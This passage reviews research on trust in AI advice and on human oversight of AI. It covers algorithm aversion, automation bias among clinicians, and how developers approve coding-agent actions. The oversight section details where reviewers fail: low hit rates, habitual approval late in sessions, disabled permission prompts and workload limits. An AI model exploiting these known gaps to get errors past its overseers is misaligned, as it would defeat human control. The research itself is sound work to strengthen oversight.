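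One possible reason is that feedback teaches people different things in the two tasks. People choosing between forecasters may expect an algorithm to be almost perfect and abandon it when it makes mistakes. If they have to make their own estimate first, they also see their own mistakes and may learn that they need help.

In another experiment, Harvey and De Baets showed people how accurate the human and algorithmic forecasts were, and this could eliminate the effects of feedback. The labels on the forecasts also influenced people's choices. A preference between "an algorithm" and "an expert" may therefore depend on what people assume about accuracy, and change once they know the figures.

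### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

These results help settle an older dispute about whether people dislike advice from algorithms. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) introduced the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to choose human forecasters over better algorithms. In their experiments, people chose between an algorithm's forecasts and human ones, either their own or another participant's. People who had seen the algorithm make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate on average, and they were more forgiving of human mistakes.

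Logg and colleagues point out that this work showed something narrower than a general distrust of algorithms, although other researchers came to cite it as proof of that. In the control groups, people chose the algorithm more often than the human.

Logg and colleagues used advice-taking tasks and found that people relied more on advice from an algorithm than on advice from other people, the opposite of aversion. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw advice of 163 pounds and guessed again. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from previous participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm had averaged people's guesses. The average weight of advice was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for the participants. At those averages, someone whose first guess was 143 pounds would move to 152 on the algorithm's advice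 and to 149 on other people's.

Logg and colleagues called this "algorithm appreciation". When they described a similar experiment to other researchers, those researchers predicted aversion. But the appreciation was weaker when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, and among experienced forecasters. National security professionals relied less on the algorithm than ordinary participants did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

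The two sets of findings are compatible. Dietvorst and colleagues found algorithm aversion when people chose between forecasters after seeing an algorithm make mistakes, whereas Logg and colleagues found algorithm appreciation when people adjusted their own estimates without having seen such mistakes. Harvey and De Baets' results suggest that even the effect of seeing mistakes depends on the task, so curators at a museum won't necessarily ignore an AI's forecasts after a month of poor ones. They may become less willing to let the AI forecast alone but still adjust their own forecasts towards its.

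### What the meta-analyses found

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), a later meta-analysis, pooled 440 effects from 76,142 participants to compare people's responses to AI and to humans. On average, people responded slightly less favourably to AI, by 0.21 standard deviations. This average is a poor guide to any particular case, because the effect in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere from 1.20 standard deviations less favourable to AI to 0.78 more favourable.

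Only 67 of the 440 effects (15%) came from measures of actual behaviour. These averaged −0.14, compared with −0.23 for the rest. The difference was not significant (p = 0.29), and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.25. People may therefore be as averse to AI in their behaviour as in their answers, or they may show no aversion in their behaviour.

Zehnle and colleagues also sorted the effects by type of response and classed 131 as behavioural, as opposed to feelings or beliefs. Only 67 effects in the whole analysis measured actual behaviour, so at least 64 of the 131 "behavioural" effects must have been things like intentions and hypothetical choices.

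The abstract of *Not all AI is created equal* reports that effects shrink as studies become more realistic, but the paper's separate comparisons provide little support for this. Aversion was slightly weaker in studies with real incentives, but slightly stronger in field settings and in studies that gave participants more than text. None of these differences was significant, and 90% of the effects came from text-only studies.

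The expertise of the human in the comparison made a clearer difference. Aversion averaged −0.27 when researchers compared AI with a human expert, but there was none (0.01) when they compared it with a non-expert. This may also help explain the appreciation that Logg and colleagues found, since their human advisers were mostly ordinary participants. A survey that asks curators to compare an AI with "an experienced colleague" will therefore be a poor guide to what they will do when the only alternative is a new volunteer.

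*Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap between words and actions. The researchers pooled 943 effects from 327 studies of customers' responses to robots, chatbots and algorithms. They reported correlations, which are converted to standard deviations in the table for comparison with Zehnle and colleagues' results. Negative numbers mean a less favourable response to the machine than to a human.

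| Comparison | Stated response | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Zehnle and colleagues, all AI | −0.23 (373 effects) | −0.14 (67 effects) |
| Gelbrich and colleagues, all machines | −0.44 (42 effects) | −0.04 (51 effects) |
| Gelbrich and colleagues, algorithms only | −0.51 (21 effects) | −0.06 (48 effects) |

In Gelbrich and colleagues' data, the stated responses are intentions towards the machine itself, such as an intention to use it, and the behaviours include choosing it. Zehnle and colleagues' stated responses also include feelings and beliefs, which may partly explain why they find a smaller gap between stated responses and behaviour. A rough test suggests that the gap in Gelbrich and colleagues' data is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.001). The gap remains when the comparison covers only algorithms, so it is not merely because researchers measured intentions more often for robots.

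However, most of these comparisons are between different studies, and researchers who measure behaviour may study easier tasks or better machines than those who measure intentions. Only three of the 51 behavioural effects concerned robots, far too few to predict whether visitors will use the museum's guide robot. Gelbrich and colleagues conclude that customers eventually choose machines, or buy from them, as if they were dealing with humans. This summarises the averages reasonably well, but the confidence intervals are also consistent with small differences in either direction.

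A third meta-analysis, *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* by Qin, Zhou and colleagues, found that people favoured AI by 0.27 standard deviations when they thought it was more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. Otherwise, they favoured humans by 0.50. The preference for AI was stronger in attitudes than in behaviour. Together with Gelbrich and colleagues' results, this suggests that people express stronger preferences, both for and against AI, than their behaviour shows.

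All three meta-analyses cover mostly older systems. The studies in Zehnle and colleagues' meta-analysis date from 2002 to 2023, and aversion to AI weakened over that period. In studies published since 2020, people judged AI's competence and performance about as favourably as a human's. A preference survey from 2018 is therefore a poor basis for predicting how people will use a current language model.

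### Asking a language model for advice

Studies of language models suggest that different things predict whether people ask for advice and whether they follow it. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people who thought more highly of generative AI's capabilities asked for its advice more often, but these beliefs did not significantly predict how much they relied on the advice they received.

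How often people already used generative AI showed the reverse pattern, as it was weakly related to reliance (r = 0.16) but not significantly related to requests (r = 0.06). These correlations are too close to show a real difference, and the larger one accounts for less than 3% of the variation in reliance. The study suggests that people decide whether to ask for advice based on a general opinion, then judge the advice itself when they see it.

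People's opinions of an AI do not always predict how often they ask it for help, either. *An Empirical Study to Understand How Students Use ChatGPT for Writing Essays* (2025) found that students' ratings of ChatGPT's usefulness and ease of use did not predict how many queries they made. Students who were less confident in their own writing made more queries, mainly for help with drafting and revising. Perhaps most students already found ChatGPT useful enough and differed more in how much help they needed. A museum that wants to predict which curators will use an AI's advice might learn more by asking how confident they are in their own forecasts than by asking what they think of AI.

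Stakes also affect how often people ask for AI advice. In an experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants asked for advice much less often when money depended on their answers. A study without stakes would therefore have overestimated how often they asked when they had money to lose or gain. The money may have made participants more careful about a source they were unsure of, and a more reliable adviser might have produced a different result.

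Experience with a chatbot can make people more comfortable asking it for advice than asking humans. After a week of seeking advice from a language model, participants in *Tailored to you* (2026) were more comfortable asking an AI chatbot than asking friends (by 0.62 standard deviations), subject-matter experts (by 0.66) or acquaintances. This is a stated preference, measured just after a week of practice. It may predict where they will take their next question, but it doesn't show whether they will follow the answer.

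Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, show how much a preference can depend on the use people have in mind. They had 121 people read replies from three AI advisers to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for family. One adviser recommended the option that fitted the participant's values and gave reasons based on those values. Another recommended the same option but gave reasons based on a competing value. The third reasoned from the participant's values but recommended the opposite option.

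Participants most often chose to ask the third adviser (40%). When they considered the same advisers for new tasks, their preference shifted by about 13 percentage points from this adviser towards the one that matched both their values and their decision. The share who wanted none of the advisers rose from 12% for consulting to 38% for letting one act on their behalf. All of these tasks were hypothetical, so the study shows that one stated preference does not predict another, but not whether either predicts behaviour.

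*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* tested real behaviour. Participants decided how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. Participants rated ChatGPT as much more trustworthy than the human advisers, by 0.92 standard deviations, but average donations did not differ significantly. They were £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice.

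This does not show that people ignored the AI. When they suggested an amount, ChatGPT and the human advisers both averaged about £36. ChatGPT also affirmed the participant's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. If an adviser affirms a plan to donate £20, a participant who trusts the adviser completely will still donate £20. Advice can also change individual donations without changing the average, if some people give more and others give less. A better test of influence would randomly assign the amount each adviser recommends and measure how far participants move towards it.

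### Which preferences can guide a forecast

A forecast of how much an AI's advice will change people's estimates needs at least three quantities:

average change = share who ask × weight of advice × distance between advice and first estimate

Suppose 80% of the museum's curators say they would like forecasts from an AI, but only half of all the curators request them on a normal day. If the curators who request forecasts give them a weight of 0.4, and the AI's forecasts differ from their own by an average of 30 visitors, the average change in forecasts across all curators will be 0.5 × 0.4 × 30 = 6 visitors. This calculation does not use the 80%, and it is approximate because the weight people give to advice depends partly on how far it is from their own view.

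Asking people to choose between advisers is most useful when real users will face the same choice. If the museum's website offers visitors one button for a chatbot and another for a member of staff, a survey that presents the same two buttons may predict which will be more popular. The survey should include the actual waiting times and the accuracy of each source, since both affect people's choices. If the website will show visitors the chatbot's answer automatically, the survey is little help in predicting whether they will act on it.

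Beliefs about an AI's capabilities may help predict who will ask for its advice, especially among people who have not yet formed a habit. Once most people consider the AI useful, their confidence in their own ability may be a better predictor. Neither predicts well how far someone will follow a particular piece of advice, which depends more on what the advice says and how confident the person and the AI each are.

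People's general preference for humans over AI is the least useful predictor of whether they will use an AI's advice. In *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025) asked representative samples in six countries whether a human or an algorithm should make the decision in ten scenarios, most of which involved serious risks. A strong majority in every country preferred a human. This result matters to a government deciding whether the public would accept automated decisions, but people who want a human to make the final decision may still ask a chatbot for advice every day.

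To predict how much curators will use its system, the museum could let them try it for a few weeks under normal conditions and record how often they request a forecast. On a random sample of days, it could ask for their own estimate first and then measure how far they move it after seeing the AI's forecast. It should include some days when the AI is likely to be wrong, such as during a train strike that the system doesn't know about.

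## Applying trust findings to human oversight of AI

When an AI system forecasts visitor numbers, a curator decides what to do with the forecast. Other AI systems act on their own while a person watches and can correct, stop or refuse their work. Regulators call this human oversight. Suppose the museum lets an AI system answer visitors' emails and asks an employee to supervise it. The museum may want to know whether visitors want a person involved, whether the employee says they would step in when a reply is wrong, and whether the employee notices and corrects wrong replies in practice.

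The museum can use a vignette to answer the question about visitors, because that question is about their opinions, and to record what the employee says they would do. But it can only learn how many wrong replies the employee catches from real or planted errors in the employee's own work.

### Public demand for a human decision

In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) had 1,919 job seekers in the United States each make eight choices between two imaginary AI hiring systems. The systems varied at random in who made the decision, what share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and what applicants could do about it.

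| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the chance that people choose it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human decides, with help from the AI | 27.2 |
| A human re-examines rejections on request | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 |

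These job seekers valued a human decision about as much as a two-thirds cut in wrongful rejections. The human's advantage was 28.5 points when the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants, and 23.9 points when it rejected 30%. How much they valued a re-examination also hardly changed with the error rate. This suggests that they didn't want a human mainly to correct mistakes. People may want a human partly because it seems more respectful, though Wang and colleagues add that applicants may doubt that a re-examination works if the system makes many errors.

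The descriptions did not mention how well the human would do the job. An employee who accepted every suggestion without reading it would still fit the description "AI suggests, human decides". In another version, the AI screened applicants and a human chose among those who passed. Participants liked this only 3 points less, even though no human would see the applicants the AI rejected.

Demand for human decisions can grow as AI becomes more familiar. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) asked representative samples of about 1,500 people in Switzerland the same questions in early 2022 and mid-2023, before and after ChatGPT's launch. The questions covered several kinds of decision and four levels of control, from a human alone to an AI alone. Support for leaving decisions to humans alone rose from 18% to 26%. The survey can't show that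 ChatGPT caused the change, and opinions may have moved again since 2023.

### What overseers say they do

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, which are AI systems that write software and take actions such as running commands or reading files. The developers described their own habits, which should be easier than predicting how they would treat an imaginary system. 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, but 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

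These answers are compatible because developers check some things and not others. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code, so careful code review does not protect against it. More developers said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) than because it was about to run a risky command (34%).

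Developers who knew of problems with agents did not necessarily review the agents' actions carefully. Of those who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. This may be because heavy users both hear of more problems and approve more actions. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, but that adjustment may not fully rule this out.

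The researchers also had to screen the survey heavily. They kept only 203 of 583 submissions, mainly because people had finished too quickly, and five submissions identified themselves as bots or language models. A vignette asking people whether they would intervene would have the same problem, and their answers would be predictions instead of reports. Since stated trust is only weakly related to reliance, there is little reason to expect a promise to intervene to predict actual intervention much better.

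### What reviewers catch

Two numbers describe how well a reviewer finds errors:

hit rate = wrong outputs flagged ÷ all wrong outputs

false-alarm rate = correct outputs flagged ÷ all correct outputs

Studies of human oversight need to measure both how often reviewers flag errors and how often they flag correct outputs, because a reviewer who flags everything will catch every error. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in some of the ratings. The experts flagged 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings.

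One reason for low hit rates is automation bias, the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the system credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

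The AI product did not exist, and few hospitals would keep a system that was wrong 30% of the time. The results could overestimate or underestimate how well radiologists oversee AI in real work. Radiologists would have less reason to be suspicious if errors were rarer, but after months with the same system they might learn where it tends to fail.

AI errors can still mislead people who have been trained to evaluate AI output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that included such training. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. Physicians offered recommendations with no planted errors scored 84.9% on average, while those offered recommendations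 with errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%.

That average includes three cases with sound advice. If the planted errors affected only the other three, they lowered physicians' scores on those cases by about 23 points, twice the overall difference. Nobody in the trial worked without AI, so the trial does not show whether bad advice was worse than none.

Medical researchers call such written cases clinical vignettes, but the physicians were doing their normal job of making a diagnosis. A trust vignette would have asked them whether they would notice a wrong recommendation. A written case still simplifies the job. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised research of this kind uses static text or structured tasks, whereas real physicians have to judge the advice while they are still questioning the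 patient.

A reviewer who agrees with a wrong AI might have made the same mistake without it. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025), eight pathologists examined 115 slides of throat tissue both with and without AI. With AI, they missed carcinoma in 35 of 312 readings, and the AI had also missed it in 19 of those. But the same pathologists had found the carcinoma when working alone in only five of those 19 cases. Overall, AI raised the share of carcinomas detected from 82.7% to 88.8%, or about 19 fewer missed readings. The AI therefore probably caused a few serious mistakes but prevented more of them.

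Reviewers can also judge a case correctly and still act on the AI's error. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which trainee radiologists categorised breast images and then recommended what to do next. When the AI's estimate was wrong but the trainees had categorised the image correctly, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the AI in 19.4% of cases. These errors would not appear in a study that measured only how trainees categorised the images.

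Some overseers have reasons not to intervene. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. For each of 12 pairs of applicants, participants chose who should get a job or a loan. Some had no AI, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some had an AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers warned those with the discriminatory AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, but participants were equally likely to follow either AI.

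However, the experiment based the professionals' pay on how well their chosen applicants performed and did not reward fairness. In interviews afterwards, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair. They also asked for better guidance on when to override an AI. An employer who wants reviewers to prevent discrimination may need to make that part of their job, because giving them the power to overrule the system did not prevent discrimination in this experiment.

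Professionals at work do not copy everything an AI gives them. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of the AI-drafted replies they were given. In a trial reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, physicians who had a chatbot's help wrote clinical notes that were not detectably different from those of physicians without it. But neither study measured how many errors the professionals caught, and a physician may ignore a draft because it is badly written or they have no time to read it.

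### Approving and interrupting coding agents

Coding agents provide unusually detailed records of oversight, because the software logs what users approve and when they interrupt. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has traditionally asked for permission before it acts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. But they rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, so they do not approve everything automatically.

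The company also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, but about 5% did after 50 or more earlier requests.

Anthropic published these results to support replacing most permission requests with an automated check. The testers worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, so they had little to lose and might be more careful at work. The fall from 17% to 5% suggests that people stop reading requests as a session goes on, although testers who got through 50 requests may have been faster and less careful from the start. The study also doesn't report how many safe commands the testers refused, so their false-alarm rate is unknown.

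As users gain experience, they approve individual actions less and interrupt more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, without necessarily approving every action.

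The interruptions are only partial evidence of that kind of oversight. Users who approve each action can refuse it, so they have less need to interrupt. In about 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing context or corrected the agent, but 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help. People who kept using the agent for 750 sessions may also have been more willing to trust it from the start.

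In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, users interrupted the agent 3.5% to 5.2% of the time but sent a correction after about 46% of prompts. They corrected the agent about as often when it did all the coding as when they shared the work. Yet sessions where the agent wrote all the code introduced about three times as many security vulnerabilities per thousand lines (0.47, against 0.15). Users were probably correcting problems they could see, such as a button that did not work. Vulnerabilities usually have no visible symptoms, so users can correct an agent often and still catch few of the most serious errors.

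### What one described error leaves out

An invented example shows how people who sincerely intend to intervene can still miss most errors. Suppose 100 people read about an AI agent that is about to delete the wrong customer's records, and 90 say they would stop it. At work, a reviewer oversees 500 actions by such an agent, five of which are wrong. The reviewer opens 10% of the actions at random and catches 90% of the errors they open:

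expected catches = 5 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.45

On average, the reviewer catches 0.45 errors out of five, or 9%. The vignette measured what people would do with an error in front of them, not whether they would open the right action to find it. The table compares other ways the same reviewer could work.

| Invented review method | Errors opened | Errors caught | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens 10% at random, catches 90% of errors opened | 0.5 | 0.45 | 9% |
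| Opens 10% at random, catches all errors opened | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10% |
| Opens 20% at random, catches 60% of errors opened | 1 | 0.6 | 12% |
| Opens the riskiest 10%, which contain four of the errors, and catches 90% | 4 | 3.6 | 72% |

Greater care with each action hardly helps. Choosing the right actions to open makes a much larger difference.

**Rare errors.** Every reader of a vignette encounters the error it describes, but the reviewer who opens actions at random will catch no errors in about 62% of batches of 500 (0.91⁵ ≈ 0.62), and may conclude that the agent makes none. With the hit rate and false-alarm rate from *EduPanel*, a reviewer who opened every action would flag, on average, 2.2 of the five wrong actions but also 49.5 of the 495 correct ones. Only about one flag in 24 would be right, and most people would probably start flagging less.

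Someone reading a vignette makes one decision while fresh, whereas an overseer may make hundreds in a day and by the end may be approving requests out of habit. Overseers may also have turned off some requests, so that they never see them. Among Claude Code users, 62% had at some point turned off permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

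**Workload.** *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses the limit on review as:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of outputs that need review, L is the time needed to review one properly, and C is the time available. If each of the 500 actions takes six minutes to check, a full review takes 50 hours. A reviewer with five hours can check 50 actions, which is the 10% in the example, so they may be working as hard as they can. If the agent then doubles its output at the same error rate, the reviewer can check only 5% of the actions. They will still catch 0.45 errors on average, but the average number they miss will rise from 4.55 to 9.55. A manager who sees only the errors the reviewer catches won't notice any change.

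Review is also tiring. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of developers said agents reduced their workload, yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely mentally demanding.

Vignettes describe the error, so readers don't have to look for it. At work, people have to check for errors, and the effort this takes depends on the task. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that a tool can be worthwhile even if people review all its output, provided that checking takes much less effort than doing the work, as when a system copies details from a document. If checking takes nearly as much effort as making the decision, as in judgement-based work, full review removes most of the benefit. This gives reviewers and their employers a reason to check less thoroughly, which the vignette leaves out.

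A vignette usually makes the reader the only person who can stop an error. At work, a reviewer may share this responsibility with a later reviewer or an automated test, and each reviewer may leave the hard checking to the other. Suppose a reviewer working alone would catch 60% of errors. Two such reviewers working independently would together catch 1 − 0.4² = 84%. But if each checked less carefully and caught only 30%, together they would catch 1 − 0.7² = 51%, fewer than the one reviewer working alone.

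### When approving without looking is reasonable

A person who approves an action without inspecting it may be making a sensible decision. Checking is worthwhile if:

error rate × catch rate × loss avoided > cost of checking

Suppose 1% of an agent's actions are wrong, the reviewer catches 90% of the errors they inspect, and each inspection takes two minutes. Checking saves time only if catching an error avoids a loss of more than 2 ÷ (0.01 × 0.90) ≈ 222 minutes. Inspecting every action therefore wastes time if the worst the agent can do is give a file the wrong name, which the user can fix in a minute, but it is worthwhile if the agent could delete the only copy of a customer database.

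Most actions by AI agents may be reversible. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible, though its own AI made the classifications. That would still be about 8,000 irreversible actions, and these most deserve a reviewer's attention.

A high approval rate alone therefore does not show overreliance. Suppose 3% of an agent's requests are bad. One user refuses exactly those, and another refuses 3% at random. Both approve 97% of requests, but the first catches every bad one and the second catches only 3% of them on average. The 97% approval rate in Claude Code is consistent with either pattern. Some of those users had also reviewed the agent's plan beforehand, which reduces the need to examine each step. Judging whether an approval was a mistake requires some information about the alternatives, as it does when people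 follow a robot that has failed. The testers' approval of an obviously dangerous command is stronger evidence of overreliance, because the right answer was clear.

How much review a system needs depends on more than its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's work and 29.6% of the second's. A likely reason is that the second system gave better signals of which answers were doubtful. *The Checking Problem* advises buyers to ask a vendor whether a system can detect its own errors and whether they can trace its citations, instead of asking how accurate it is.

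### Evidence for effective oversight

Pan and colleagues studied 86 deployed agent systems and found that 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate their work, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act explicitly mentions automation bias, as Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) discuss in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, and requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system.

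People's awareness that AI can fail is weak evidence that their oversight works. The physicians in Pakistan had learned to evaluate AI output critically and still did worse when it was wrong, and the developers who had heard of problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. In a policy brief written while European legislators were debating the Act, Walter (2023) proposed the stricter rule that organisations should use human monitors only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the case at hand.

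Proof that human oversight works would include the reviewers' hit rate and false-alarm rate, measured under their normal workload and over long enough for habits to form. It should also show that reviewers stop the errors they notice before those errors do damage, and it should report serious errors separately from trivial ones. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a medical review, recommends measuring time and workload, and recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. Researchers can then count how often clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's result, and how often they changed a wrong answer to a right one.

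Estimating a hit rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 errors, which means reviewing about 10,000 actions if the error rate is 1%. Researchers can plant errors to save time, but a reviewer who keeps finding them will become more suspicious, and the measured hit rate will be too high. Researchers can avoid this by planting very few errors for each person and studying many people. In Anthropic's experiment, each tester saw a single dangerous command, which kept errors rare and still allowed the hit rate to be measured to within about two percentage points. An employer with 20 reviewers could do something similar by planting one harmless error a week for each of them over several months.

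## Testing whether a finding transfers

Suppose more people in the museum's vignette study said they would follow a guide robot if it explained its route. If a manufacturer then lent the museum a robot for a month, the museum could test whether the explanation has the same effect on people who meet the robot.

### The procedure

The museum should first name the behaviour it wants to predict in terms an observer can count, such as "following the robot past a marked exit in a safe drill", because "trust in the robot" is too vague. The vignette should describe the same drill and ask readers whether they would follow the robot, so that the two results can be compared.

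The next step is to cross the design feature with the medium by testing every combination of the two, which takes four groups. The results in the table are invented.

| Share who follow | Silent robot | Robot that explains | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who read about it | 50% | 70% | 20 points |
| People who meet it | 70% | 80% | 10 points |

The vignette overstates the effect of the explanation by 10 points. As with the ice-cream robot, testing only one version in each medium would not have shown this.

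The groups should differ only in whether they read about the robot or meet it, so the safest method is to recruit everyone in the same way and then assign them to a group at random. Keeping the task the same is harder. Dallas, Getachew and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming*, had people guard computer servers with the help of patrol robots, either in two university buildings or in a virtual copy modelled on the building plans. They matched each avatar's speed to the participant's measured walking speed. Yet reported workload differed significantly between the two groups of 14, and interviews revealed differences in their strategies and in the type of trust they had in the robots.

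Viewing conditions sometimes change along with the medium. Schreiter and colleagues' online participants could replay each video of the robot's signals, while the museum visitors watched in groups of 5 to 30. These differences may explain some of the fall in understanding.

Before collecting data, the museum also has to decide how large a difference between the two effects would matter. In their review of statistical methods, *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, Patra and Jha (2026) recommend justifying this margin on practical grounds. If the explanation has to add at least 10 points to justify the delay it causes, and it added 20 in the vignette study, the margin is 10. The effect in real interaction could be up to 10 points smaller without changing the decision.

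When there is no practical basis for a margin, *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) suggests using the smallest effect that the researchers have the resources to detect. That is better than having no margin, but the margin then depends more on the study's budget than on the decision the study is meant to inform.

### Testing for both difference and equivalence

The usual equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests, here one against a difference of −10 points and one against +10. Both are significant at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −10 and 10.

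Lakens explains that running an equivalence test alongside an ordinary significance test has four possible outcomes. The table shows them for the museum example, again with invented numbers.

| Difference between the effects (90% interval) | Differs from zero? | Within the margin? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points (−4 to 8) | Not shown | Yes | The effect transfers, within 10 points |
| 6 points (3 to 9) | Yes | Yes | The effects differ, but too little to matter |
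| 18 points (12 to 24) | Yes | No | The size of the effect does not transfer |
| 7 points (−3 to 17) | Not shown | Not shown | The study cannot tell |

Researchers often treat the lack of a significant difference as evidence that a finding transfers. Frederiksen suggests that the repair robot's "instructional value transferred" to real hardware because ratings of helpfulness did not differ significantly (p = 0.37), but only 20 people handled the hardware. In *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?*, Esterwood, Guan and colleagues (2025) pooled studies comparing robots in the room with robots on screens or in virtual reality. They found no significant differences in how humanlike people found the robots, in social presence or in engagement, and concluded that the substitutes are "viable alternatives". Their methods section describes no equivalence test, and only 10 to 12 studies supplied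 usable data on each outcome. The results also varied between studies, so an average difference near zero could hide differences in both directions.

Because the conclusion depends on the margin, *Replication of "null results"* (2023) recommends repeating the equivalence test with other margins. The museum should tell readers if it could claim equivalence with a margin of 10 points but not 9.

### How many people a test of transfer needs

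For 80% power and a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of people per group is roughly:

to detect an effect in one medium: n = 2 × (1.960 + 0.842)² ÷ d²

to detect a change in the effect between media: n = 4 × (1.960 + 0.842)² ÷ D²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations and D is the difference between the effects in the two media. The multiplier doubles because the second comparison combines the random error of four group averages instead of two. The table shows the numbers for a feature whose effect in vignettes is 0.5 standard deviations.

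| What the study has to detect | D | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The effect itself, in one medium | | 63 | 126 |
| Its complete disappearance in live interaction | 0.50 | 126 | 504 |
| A fall of 70% | 0.35 | 257 | 1,028 |
| A fall of half | 0.25 | 503 | 2,012 |

The last total is 16 times the first, the ratio in the title of the blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). According to a calculation on the methods blog Data Colada, if researchers keep the original group size, a study with an 80% chance of detecting an effect has only a 51% chance of detecting its complete disappearance.

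Showing equivalence takes slightly more people than detecting a difference of the same size. By Lakens' formula, adapted to four groups, a study needs about 549 people in each group to show that two effects differ by less than 0.25 standard deviations, even if the effects are identical. Studies that measure whether or not people do something also need large samples. To detect the 10-point difference in its invented results, the museum would need about 650 people per group, and 1,300 of them would have to meet the robot.

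The museum can run fewer live sessions if it recruits more vignette readers. With 500 people in each vignette group, it needs 72 people in each live group, instead of 126, to detect that a 0.5 effect has disappeared completely. Adding readers can't reduce this below 63, because the live averages have random error of their own.

Having each person judge both versions of the robot reduces the required sample even more. If a person's two ratings correlate at 0.5, the same test needs 63 people per medium, or 126 in total instead of 504. But participants who see both versions may guess what the study is about, and an alarm meant to surprise them will do so only the first time.

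### Vid2Real: a robot at a door

In Hauser and colleagues' Vid2Real method, researchers design a live study first, then make videos that match it. They demonstrated it with a four-legged robot that needs someone to press a button to open a building's doors. They filmed at the door where the live study would take place, from the viewpoint of a person walking up to it, and told viewers to imagine being that person. Viewers therefore did not have to interpret an actor's reactions. Filming also exposed problems before the live study began, such as people opening the door from inside.

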